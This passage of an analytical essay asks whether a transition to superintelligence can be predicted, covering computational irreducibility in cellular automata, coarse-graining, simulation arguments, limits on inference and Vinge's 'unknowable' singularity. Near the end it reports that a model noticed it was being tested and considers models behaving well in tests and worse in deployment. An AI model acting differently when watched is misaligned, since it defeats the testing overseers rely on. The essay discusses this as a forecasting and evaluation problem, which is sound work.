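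Even Rule 30 has predictable parts. Since a cell affects only its immediate neighbours, a cell a million places from the start must stay dead until the millionth step. Each diagonal parallel to the pattern's right edge also repeats after some power of two. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler calculates that this period reaches 4,194,304 rows by the 54th diagonal. The middle column crosses ever deeper diagonals, so this order doesn't help with the prize questions. Someone could therefore know the pattern's maximum width at any future step, and much about its edge, but have no quick way to find the state of its central cell.

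### What is proved and what is only suspected

The firmest results concern universal systems, which can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting pattern. The Game of Life and Rule 110, an elementary cellular automaton, are both universal. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

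The result also makes the long-run behaviour of the Game of Life undecidable. For any given program, people can build a Life pattern that imitates it and erases itself if the program stops. A method for deciding whether each pattern dies out would therefore also decide whether each program stops, which is impossible.

This rules out only a general method, one that works for every starting pattern and for unlimited time. We can still prove the answer for some patterns, such as the R pentomino, and we can find the state of any finite pattern at step one million by computing that far. Irreducibility concerns how much work that computation takes. Computer scientists have proved that some computations cannot be drastically shortened by any method. A universal automaton can run those computations, so no method can drastically shorten all of its runs.

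None of this shows that a particular complicated-looking process is irreducible. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complex or random-looking behaviour are irreducible. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists whether Rule 30 is universal as an unsolved problem, and Rule 30 might be irreducible without being universal. It is much easier to show that a shortcut exists, by producing one, than to show that nobody will ever find one.

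Computer scientists have long assumed that some problems have no shortcut, and some of these assumptions may be false. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. It concerns the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy many short logical conditions at once, and says that the work needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method is used. Hundreds of papers rely on it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-produced proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Both companies had checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics,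 but independent scientists had not yet confirmed either result, and neither algorithm makes practical software faster. If the proofs are correct, most experts were wrong for 27 years in believing that this problem had no shortcut.

However, finding a shortcut doesn't always reveal what a process will do in the long run. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that studied Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The system looked for recurring structures in simulations of the machines, used the language model Gemini to propose rules to explain them, and then proved the rules in Lean. It found rules for 11 machines that nobody was known to have analysed before. Each rule covers many steps at once, much as the formula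 for Rule 90 does, but nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines ever stops. The researchers had to run the machines before they found the rules, so this work also combined simulation and analysis.

### Predicting less than everything

The main reply to Wolfram is that people rarely need to know the state of every cell. A gas contains far too many molecules for anyone to follow, but engineers can predict its pressure from its temperature and volume. This approach, called coarse-graining, describes a system with fewer, larger-scale variables. In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining would work on the 256 elementary automata (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*).

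Their method starts by dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells. They computed what happens to a block over *N* steps for every possible combination of that block and its two neighbours. Then they looked for a way to label the blocks that throws away some of the detail. A block of three cells has eight possible states, for instance, and one might label it "full" when all three cells are live and "not full" otherwise. The labelling works only if the labels of three adjacent blocks always determine the next label of the middle one, whatever the hidden cells are doing. If it works, the labels follow an automaton of their own:

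P(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(P(a))

Here *a* is the starting row, *f* is the original rule, *g* is the coarse rule, P replaces blocks with labels, and the superscripts are numbers of steps. Running the original automaton for *Nt* steps and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the starting row and then running the coarse rule for *t* steps. The physicists required this to hold exactly for every starting row.

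Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with live and dead cells exchanged. Rule 30 is the best-known candidate for irreducibility. In a longer account from 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that larger blocks would work for these rules and that they lacked the computing power to find them. The search grows very quickly with block size. There are 65,534 non-trivial ways to apply two labels to blocks of four cells, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

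Such a description makes some of Rule 146's behaviour predictable. The rule produces a seemingly random pattern from most starting rows, but if we group the cells into blocks of three and label each block "full" or "not full", the blocks follow the very simple Rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays full only if it and both its neighbours were full. A stretch of ten full blocks therefore loses one at each end in every coarse step, and none are left after five coarse steps, or fifteen of the original ones. We can predict when the stretch will disappear without computing the cells around it.

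The coarse rule leaves out the fine texture that fills most of the picture, since a block with two live cells gets the same label as an empty one. That texture affects how the original automaton evolves. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in the starting row without changing any labels, the difference spread without limit, but the coarse picture stayed the same. Whether the lost detail is important depends on what someone wants to know.

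Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, is a more familiar example. Each live cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The coarse rule shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where there is a jam, but not which cell in a pair a car occupies.

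But the figure of 240 overstates how much one can predict. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible, and their coarse descriptions of it are of little use. One reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 labels. Another marks only the five-cell sequence 01010, which Rule 110 never produces, so the coarse picture stays blank after the start. This lets us correctly predict something about an irreducible process, but only that one short sequence won't come back.

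They also constructed an example showing that an irreducible process can have nontrivial features that are predictable. Each cell contains a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. There is no general shortcut for computing the letters, but the digits are easy to predict because the letters never affect them. The example is artificial, but a data centre is somewhat similar. Its operators can forecast its electricity use fairly well from the number of chips and how busy they are, without knowing what the programs will output.

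Finding a good coarse description is a further problem. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, compared models of large-scale behaviour in the Game of Life. Simple models of the overall pattern predicted well after he fitted them to simulation data, but a model he built from the rule for individual cells failed. This is one study of one automaton, but it suggests that people may need to watch a system run before they can find the regularities that make it predictable. People can't rerun the history of AI as they can the Game of Life, so they would have to find those regularities in earlier stages of the same process or in similar technological changes.

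*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) takes Israeli and Goldenfeld's result as a reason for optimism about social science, because a predictive theory may only require finding the right level of description. That may be so, but the physicists could check every candidate description against every possible combination of blocks. An economist who thinks output, prices and employment are the right variables can check them only against the historical record, and the relations between them can change.

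### What it would take to call a transition irreducible

Before anyone can prove that a society is computationally irreducible, they have to specify its state and the rules by which it changes. An automaton's definition includes both. Nobody has written down such rules for a society, and outside events, such as an earthquake or a new virus, can change its course. People may reasonably suspect that a society is irreducible, but so far the process has not been defined precisely enough for a proof.

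Knowing that a society contains computers, and so can carry out any computation, tells us very little about what we can forecast there. The results about universal systems seem to apply to such a society, just as they would to a country with one laptop (if we ignore the laptop's limited memory). Suppose a government set next year's tax rate by the result of a very long computation that had no shortcut. Nobody could predict the tax rate without doing the computation, but forecasts of next year's population would be about as good as before.

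Anyone who claims that a process is irreducible has to name the feature they mean and rule out every shorter way of deriving it, including coarse descriptions that ignore nearly everything else. Mathematicians have not done this for the central column of Rule 30, a cellular automaton whose rule can be stated in one sentence. The lack of a successful theory of AI transitions is much weaker evidence of irreducibility, because people have studied them only briefly and agree on few of the relevant facts.

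*Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. One reason to accept the point about unpredictability is that irreducibility limits how far the work of prediction can be reduced, but not how fast that work can be done. An ordinary computer runs the R pentomino in the Game of Life to step 1,103 in well under a second, while somebody playing with counters on a board would need days. The player could use the computer to learn the outcome on the first morning. An irreducible process is unpredictable in practice only if nobody can run an accurate copy of it faster than the original.

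The detailed character of the new minds is the most plausible example of an outcome that can be known only by running the process. Developers of large language models can forecast a model's average error in predicting text fairly well from smaller training runs, but they mostly learn what the finished model can do by training and testing it. This is what we would expect if particular abilities depended on details that matter little to the average error, although someone may yet find a way to predict the abilities without training the full model.

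The date and pace of a transition seem closer to the averages, because they depend partly on quantities that people can measure, such as computing power and spending. But even a simple question about a large system can depend on small details. Whether a pattern in the Game of Life dies out is a yes-or-no question about the whole grid, yet a single cell can change the answer. Two live cells side by side vanish after one step, but adding a third in line makes a pattern that blinks forever. No general method can determine whether any given pattern will die out.

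Whether humans would keep control after a transition is also a yes-or-no question about the whole. The answer might not depend on the details, just as the solid stretches in Rule 146 shrink at the same rate whatever the cells around them do. Or it might depend on a small detail, as in the Life patterns, where one extra cell can change the result. People can partly test this without predicting the whole transition, by varying a model's starting assumptions and seeing how often the answer changes, though the test is only as good as the model. If the answer stayed the same across a wide range of assumptions, being unable to predict the details would be a weak objection to the forecast.

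## Would a simulation good enough to predict the transition be the transition itself?

An irreducible process is still predictable if people can run an accurate copy of it faster than the original. Roden's boldest claim would rule this out for the arrival of posthumans, because an accurate copy would itself produce posthumans.

In his 2011 summary, Roden writes that nobody could anticipate a disconnection without running simulations with "singularity-inducing potential". He goes further in his theory-fiction five years later, writing that predicting an emergent phenomenon takes a simulation with "relevantly similar properties" and that a genuine predictor of a future AI would tend to generate the same kinds of differences as the AI itself. The distinction between a disconnection and a simulation of one then seems to vanish. He hedges by adding that, at the least, nobody could tell without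 running a predictor whether it would have this effect. In his 2012 academic chapter, he is more cautious and says only that the process must run its course before anyone can know how it turns out.

The two versions need different evidence. The 2011 version is about what a simulation might cause. A simulation could set off the transition without being the transition, just as a film about a riot can start a real one. According to the 2016 version, the simulation would itself count as the transition, even if nobody ever looked at the output.

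### When a simulation is the thing it simulates

When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was playing chess, not just simulating it. Chess pieces can be plastic, ivory or people standing in a courtyard, and a game can take three minutes or, by post, three years. Anything that follows the rules in the right order is a game of chess. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro calls a structure like this freestanding. A defence in baseball is not freestanding, in his view, because piles of rocks placed exactly where the fielders should stand would not be a defence.

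One might object that the rocks are a poor simulation, since they copy the fielders' positions but can't catch a ball or throw it to first base. On this view, a full simulation reproduces every relevant part of a system at every step, so it always duplicates the system. Roden's 2016 claim would then be true, but it would apply equally to any system, even a bus queue, and we would learn little from it about computer forecasts. Engineers would have to put nine robots on a field to reproduce every relevant part of a baseball defence, including how it stops a real ball, and few people would call the result a simulation.

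Whether a simulation is full depends on which parts are relevant, and that depends on the question. Someone who models a stock market usually treats each investor as a single part and ignores the investor's thoughts. Someone who models one investor's reasoning may treat neurons as the parts. A simulation that is full for the first modeller leaves out almost everything that interests the second. So we can't say whether a full simulation of the transition would be the transition until someone specifies which parts it has to include.

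The question is fairly easy to answer if the first superintelligence is a computer program, because simulating a program accurately, step by step, means running it. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects must share it. Wetness is not an organizational invariant, since a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but being a computer is. A simulated computer really computes, so real mathematicians could publish a valid proof found by a simulated mathematician.

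Philosophers disagree about whether the same goes for conscious minds. John Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He thought brains produce understanding through their particular biology and that a program copies only the pattern.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is an organizational invariant. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and keeps saying they are conscious. If they lost consciousness along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean that all of a person's experience depended on a single neuron, or even part of one. If it faded, someone could lose most of their experience without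 noticing. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain.

The case against fading is the weaker part of this argument. Some people blinded by damage to the visual part of the brain insist they can still see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But those patients also misdescribe what is in front of them, whereas the person with the replacement neurons would describe it correctly every time. This difference seems to favour Chalmers but doesn't prove him right, and nobody has a test for consciousness that could settle the matter.

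Forecasters can mostly leave this dispute aside. Even if Searle is right that the simulation would understand nothing, it could still give all the right answers. As Chalmers points out, systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. If a simulated engineer designs a better chip, a real factory can make it. The dispute matters more for ethics, because if Chalmers is right, simulating a war in full detail would make conscious beings suffer through it.

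The equivalence between a simulation and the real thing is much weaker for the economy and society around the minds than for the minds themselves. A simulated harvest feeds nobody outside the simulation. Institutions fall somewhere in between, because a simulated bank can keep an accurate ledger, but no real court will enforce the debts it records. A technological singularity includes a transformation of the world, so a simulation could contain a real superintelligence without being a singularity, if the world outside stayed much as it was.

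Roden's own definition also counts against the 2016 version, because posthumans have to be able to manage without the Wide Human. The inhabitants of a simulation live on computers that people build, power and repair, and a simulated power station could not supply those computers with electricity. However strange and clever the inhabitants became, they would still depend on people, so they would not have disconnected. The 2011 version survives this objection, because such minds might later find a way to become independent, perhaps with help from people who had read the simulation's output.

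### How much of the world does a forecast need?

Both versions also assume that only a very detailed simulation could predict a disconnection. But a useful model can leave out the parts that would make it an instance of what it predicts. For example, predicting whether an electricity shortage will limit the number of AI systems in 2030 requires figures for power stations, chips and spending, but no simulated minds. Economists' growth models don't include simulated minds either.

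Some questions do depend on what the minds would do, and a small copy is a natural way to try to answer them. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude predicted the drag on full-size ships by towing wax models through a tank. He could not simply scale up a model's drag, because wave drag and friction change differently with size. A model one-sixteenth as long as the ship has to move at a quarter of the ship's speed to make waves of the right shape. Froude calculated the friction separately and compared his method with measurements from a real warship.

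Researchers could likewise put a few hundred AI agents to work for a month and watch what they do. But nobody knows scaling rules like Froude's for societies of AI agents. A hundred times as many artificial researchers might make discoveries a hundred times as fast, or only ten times as fast because they kept waiting for the same experiments. Large groups might also do things that small groups never do. Until someone finds out how such effects change with size, a small group's behavior is poor evidence of how a large society would behave.

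A simulation must also finish in time. Suppose that the transition is *T* years away and that the computer simulates *r* years of history in each real year. The simulation reaches the transition after *T*/*r* years, so the warning it gives is

*T*(1 − 1/*r*) years.

If the transition is ten years away, a simulation running at double speed gives five years' warning, and one running 25% faster than reality gives two. At half speed, it finishes ten years too late. Chalmers notes that minds in a virtual world can run no faster than the underlying computer allows, and that simulating something like a whole physical world would take enormous processing power. The most faithful simulations are therefore likely to be the slowest. A simulation slower than reality might eventually contain a real superintelligence, but it would give no warning because superintelligence would arrive in the outside world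 first.

Roden's claim is most convincing for a fast simulation, which has the opposite problem. If an accurately simulated superintelligence is a superintelligence, any simulation that warns of the first one by reproducing it has to create one earlier. Suppose a simulation reproduces every mind in full, starts in 2030, runs at double speed and shows the first superintelligence appearing in 2040. It reaches that point in 2035, so the first superintelligence appears that year on the forecasters' own computer, and their forecast of 2040 is already wrong when they read it.

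A simulation that leaves out the new mind would not be the transition itself. For example, forecasters could stop the run in the simulated year 2039, when the engineers in it have nearly finished their machine but have not switched it on. The forecasters would learn roughly when to expect the machine, but not what it would do.

A full simulation of a society would also have to include the society's computers. If the programs on those computers have no shortcuts, simulating all the computers at double speed takes about twice their combined computing power. The computer running the simulation is one of them, so it can't have that much power. Nobody inside the world can therefore fully simulate it ahead of events, unless the simulation skips some of what the computers do.

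### Predicting a world from inside it

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. He did not say whether this intellect was part of the world it predicted. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but no person or machine inside it could, however powerful.

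In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper tried to establish something similar with three arguments about machines that predict their own future. As Rummens and Cuypers summarize them, two concern information. A machine that describes everything it does must also describe its own describing, and it can't contain enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has similar trouble with his autobiography, because after a year of writing he has only reached the first day of his life.

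These two arguments apply to a machine with limited capacity that needs a very detailed description of itself. They don't rule out a second, larger machine predicting the first, or a machine predicting its own behaviour in outline, as most people can predict that they will be asleep at four in the morning.

Popper's remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He inferred that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the machine doesn't have to consider the question. Engineers could build one that prints an error message whenever anyone asks it about mathematics, and could predict that message. Rummens and Cuypers add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully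 convincing.

Their own argument needs only two machines. At noon, the first has to write down whether the second will choose 0 or 1 an hour later. The second reads the prediction and does the opposite, which takes a few lines of code and no free will. The first machine will be wrong whatever it writes, and more knowledge or computing power won't help. But the outcome can still be known in advance. If the first machine always writes 0 when it can't find a correct prediction, anyone can work out that the second will choose 1. The first machine can work this out too, but if it writes 1, the second will choose 0.

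The paradox arises only when the prediction reaches something that will defy it. A forecast kept secret avoids the problem, and so does a forecast of an eclipse, because forecasts don't affect the Moon's motion.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe. Any device that predicts, observes or remembers is part of that universe, so the history *u* fixes both how someone sets the device up, *X*(*u*), and its answer, *Y*(*u*). The setup includes the question. The answer is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(*u*) be the fact that someone wants to know, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

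whenever *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise.

So if the sky can be clear or cloudy, one setup must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" and another must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" The definition is broad enough to count a device that is right by accident.

Even so, every device fails to infer something. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own answer and ask the device whether that answer will be no. A correct reply would need *Y* = −*Y*, which is false for both 1 and −1.

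Some questions force the device to answer wrongly even though they don't mention it. Suppose the universe has deterministic and reversible laws, and the device will answer at eleven o'clock. We take every state the universe could be in at eleven with the device answering yes, and calculate the set of states these become by noon. We then ask the device whether the universe will be outside this noon set at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

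Wolpert's proof does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it applies even to devices with unlimited computing power. It holds even if someone types the correct answer into the device beforehand. The obstacle is therefore not the difficulty of running the simulation, and the theorem does not support Roden's idea that an accurate predictor would turn into the event.

It also rules out much less than it may seem to. Every device has some question it can't reliably answer, but for any given question, some device can. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want answers to particular questions. The question a given computer can't reliably answer is tied to that computer's own output. "Will humans be alive in 2100?" would be such a question only if the computer's answer had the right kind of influence on whether they survived. Inference in this sense also requires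 guaranteed correctness, so a device that can't infer something may still be right about it nearly every time.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) states a second theorem, that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice whether Bob will answer no. They can't both be right. If Bob correctly says yes, then Alice has said yes, and she is wrong because Bob didn't say no. If Bob correctly says no, then Alice has said no, and she is wrong because Bob did say no.

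According to the theorem, if two AI companies each had a machine for predicting the other machine's output, at least one of the machines could not be guaranteed to be right every time. The same would apply to a human forecaster and a superintelligence trying to predict each other's answers. But the theorem doesn't rule out both companies correctly forecasting each other's electricity use next year.

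### Societies of language models, and tests before release

Researchers have begun to simulate groups of people by having language models play them. In late 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched the person's answers about 69 per cent of the time. The people matched their own answers about 81 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model did 85 per cent as well as they did.

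A group based largely at Columbia University reported a less encouraging result in 2025 from a "mega-study" of digital twins. The researchers built a language-model twin of each participant from the person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. They then compared the twins with the participants in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the participants' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The twins also varied less than real people do, which matters for forecasting a society because a few unusual people can found a company or start a riot.

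Other projects let the simulated people interact. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described AgentSociety, a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents with about five million interactions. They used it to study political polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, a basic income and a hurricane, and reported that its results resembled reality. This resemblance is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about forecasting, because language models were trained on a great deal of text about polarization and hurricanes and may be repeating known patterns. A critical review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg that year found that many such simulations had been judged only by whether they looked believable.

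The transition to superintelligence is especially hard to simulate with this method. A language model's training data contains no record of such a transition, and prompting the model to play a much more capable mind can't reveal what that mind would do. The simulated agents may still be informative about how AI agents behave. If much of a future economy consists of AI agents that trade with one another, then 10,000 agents trading on a test server are a small example of that economy, even though they would only roughly imitate 10,000 human traders.

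Before releasing a model, developers might test it in a simulated office, with invented colleagues and files, and watch what it does. The office is a partial simulation, but the model is the same program that customers will later use, so the test is a small-scale run of the mind whose behavior the developers want to predict. If a company ever builds a superintelligent model, a superintelligence will already be operating during its first test, though the wider world may not have changed yet.

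Small tests limit what the developers can learn. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but ten million tasks a day would produce about a hundred disasters daily. The developers would have to test the model on about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Testing one copy at a time would also miss anything that only large groups of copies do.

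An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well in the simulated office and worse in a real one, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

Developers can test a model only after building it, so a test gives no warning that the model is coming, though it can give warning of what the model will do once millions of people use it. How much the test reveals about the next model depends on how similar the two models are. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, testing every one could reveal many dangerous abilities while they are still weak. But if a model is far more capable than the one before it, developers may first learn what it can do by running it.

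## Can humans foresee anything about minds greater than their own?

Nobody can test a superintelligence before someone builds it, but people might still infer something about it from what they know about minds in general. Vinge often denied that they could. In his 1993 essay, he reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Two years later he told *Wired* that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

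Vernor Vinge compared people with animals to argue that we cannot predict what follows a singularity. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. If superhuman minds are as far above us as we are above a goldfish, we should expect to understand as little about them as a goldfish understands about us.

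### Goldfish, butterflies and fog

This claim drew more criticism than any other in the 1998 exchange that Hanson organized. Vinge found that interesting because his audiences had usually objected to an earlier step, the idea that machines could equal humans at all.

Hanson's main objection was that the analogy ranks all minds on a single scale, on which none can understand another that is much higher. He thought goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have a general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems and narrow ones. Hanson knew of no similar distinction between human minds and more capable ones. He granted that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable new minds, but saw little reason to think they couldn't learn those concepts.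 He also noted that groups already understand things that none of their members does.

Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, defended a similar view with the theory of computation. He argued that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, so a superhuman mind might differ from ours as a computer with more memory differs from one with less, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. That is true in principle, but a person doing one step a second would need about 32,000 years for a trillion steps, which a laptop finishes in minutes. A person can also follow every step of a computation without seeing what it is for.

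People might be unable to foresee superhuman minds even if Hanson is right that they could understand them. On foresight, he concluded more modestly that there is no sharp horizon and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". In a fog, people can see large things from further away than small ones, so his image is compatible with knowing the broad outcome of a transition but not its details.

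Sandberg complained that people would say nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity and then end the discussion, much as religious believers stop at the will of God. Hanson agreed and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to make predictions. The claim may still be true even if it discourages people from trying, but those who accept it in advance are unlikely to find out if it is false.

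Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on a public mailing list, where the programmer Hal Finney considered the analogy from the animal's side. He wrote that an insect understands nothing, so it is odd to single out its failure to understand people. But it does have a working model of its surroundings. A butterfly finds flowers and flees from large animals, including humans, some of whom want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well living with people. Finney concluded that we might similarly predict the simple aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter to us, without understanding posthuman thought.

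However, lice adapted to living on people through natural selection over countless generations, not because any louse worked out how. Humans would have no such history with the first superintelligence. The dodo had none with humans, and it died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius in 1598. A butterfly's model of humans may be good enough to dodge a net, but it leaves out the behaviour that threatens the butterfly most, such as building a housing estate on its meadow. Unlike these animals, people can reason about a danger they have never met, but they would have to know which simple aspects of posthuman behaviour mattered.

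The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what no mind can do. If the theory of relativity is right, a superintelligence can't send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can learn about the limits of a future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge, who had suggested that a superhuman world could achieve any goal that humans can state and objectively measure, accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. But a superintelligence could do almost anything to human society within these limits, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how institutions would develop.

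### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom made the boldest claim about how much people could know. He was confident that a superintelligence would start colonizing space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what several independent superintelligences would do if they competed.

Bostrom then suggested a way to predict much more. He reasoned that humans will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. Each value therefore has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. If only a few values are common among the people who will be influential when the first superintelligence appears, then only a few end states are likely. He called this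 the track hypothesis, because events that started down one of these tracks would continue to its end. To forecast the outcome, people would mainly have to find out what the superintelligence's creators will value.

Bostrom admitted that this could leave much unknown. Someone might know that a superintelligence will maximize pleasure but be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would be like. In that sense, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He thought people could still make useful predictions about many aspects of posthumans' behaviour.

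Even if creators can pass on their values, the argument has a gap, because a value such as happiness doesn't determine a single end state. Two designers who both chose happiness could produce very different worlds if only one of them counted animals, or if one measured happiness by what people say and the other by their brain activity. The number of tracks depends on how many such choices the designers would have to make, and it could be very large.

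### What remained of the wall

Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson, writing that he had no "killer argument" against him. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while a far larger collection of unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People might find such a creature fairly easy to talk to, but it might be unable to explain how it reached its conclusions, just as most people can't explain how they recognize a face.

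On 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the central issue was now how fast the change would come. On 16 September, Vinge repeated to the list his milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and added that this did not restrict what the posthuman world might be like. Hanson then gave up on the debate, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

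In his notes for the 2005 talk, Vinge made the milder claim that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is compatible with most of what the critics wanted. A novel in a foreign language is harder to understand than one in the reader's own, but the reader may still be able to tell that it is a murder mystery. Vinge did not always keep to the milder claim, however, and later told Reason that such events are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

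At a conference in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave Vinge a different answer. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he meant to take part in the change and expected it to look smooth and clear from the inside. When Vinge told Orban this story, Vinge conceded that his own claim might be moot if people become smarter along the way. That would help participants understand the transition as it happened, but it would not help anyone predict the outcome today, nor would it help those who stay behind understand it.

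### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also took part in the 1998 discussion, later made a more precise argument that doesn't rely on comparisons with animals. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses it to explain why Deep Blue's programmers could foresee that it would try to win but not which moves it would make. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, where we can predict that a smarter agent will reach its goals but not which particular actions it will take.

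In "Unpredictability of AI", Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof shows only that people must fail to predict *some* of a superintelligence's decisions. When a chess player has just one legal move, even a beginner can predict it. A good amateur might guess 95 per cent of a champion's moves and still lose because of the other 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. We can't tell from the proof whether people would fail to predict most of a superintelligence's decisions or just a few, although a few could be enough to decide the outcome.

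The proof also does not account for people who use tools to predict. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program, with the same settings and on the same hardware, can predict its next move without understanding why it is good. They can also play as well as the program by relaying its moves, without becoming a strong player themselves. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore holds for unaided people, or for people whose tools are weaker than the machine. The exception is of little practical use for predicting a superintelligence, because whoever ran the copy would already have built one.

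Predicting the result is much easier. The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess estimates a player's expected score from the gap between two ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, the expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, this gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points, perhaps from 82 wins and 18 draws. With a gap of 800 points, the figure is 0.99. A spectator who knows only the ratings can forecast the score of a long match quite accurately without knowing what either player will do on move 20. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger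 than any human player.

But Elo ratings summarize games that the players have already played, and a new superintelligence would have no such record, so Yudkowsky's forecast needs another basis. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, included in the online collection Read the Sequences, he says he can predict the outcome of a game between Kasparov and a weaker player, "Mr. G", because he knows Kasparov's goals and expects him to be powerful enough to achieve them. He expects the final position to be one of the vast number that count as wins for Kasparov, and any of a vast number of other positions would prove him wrong.

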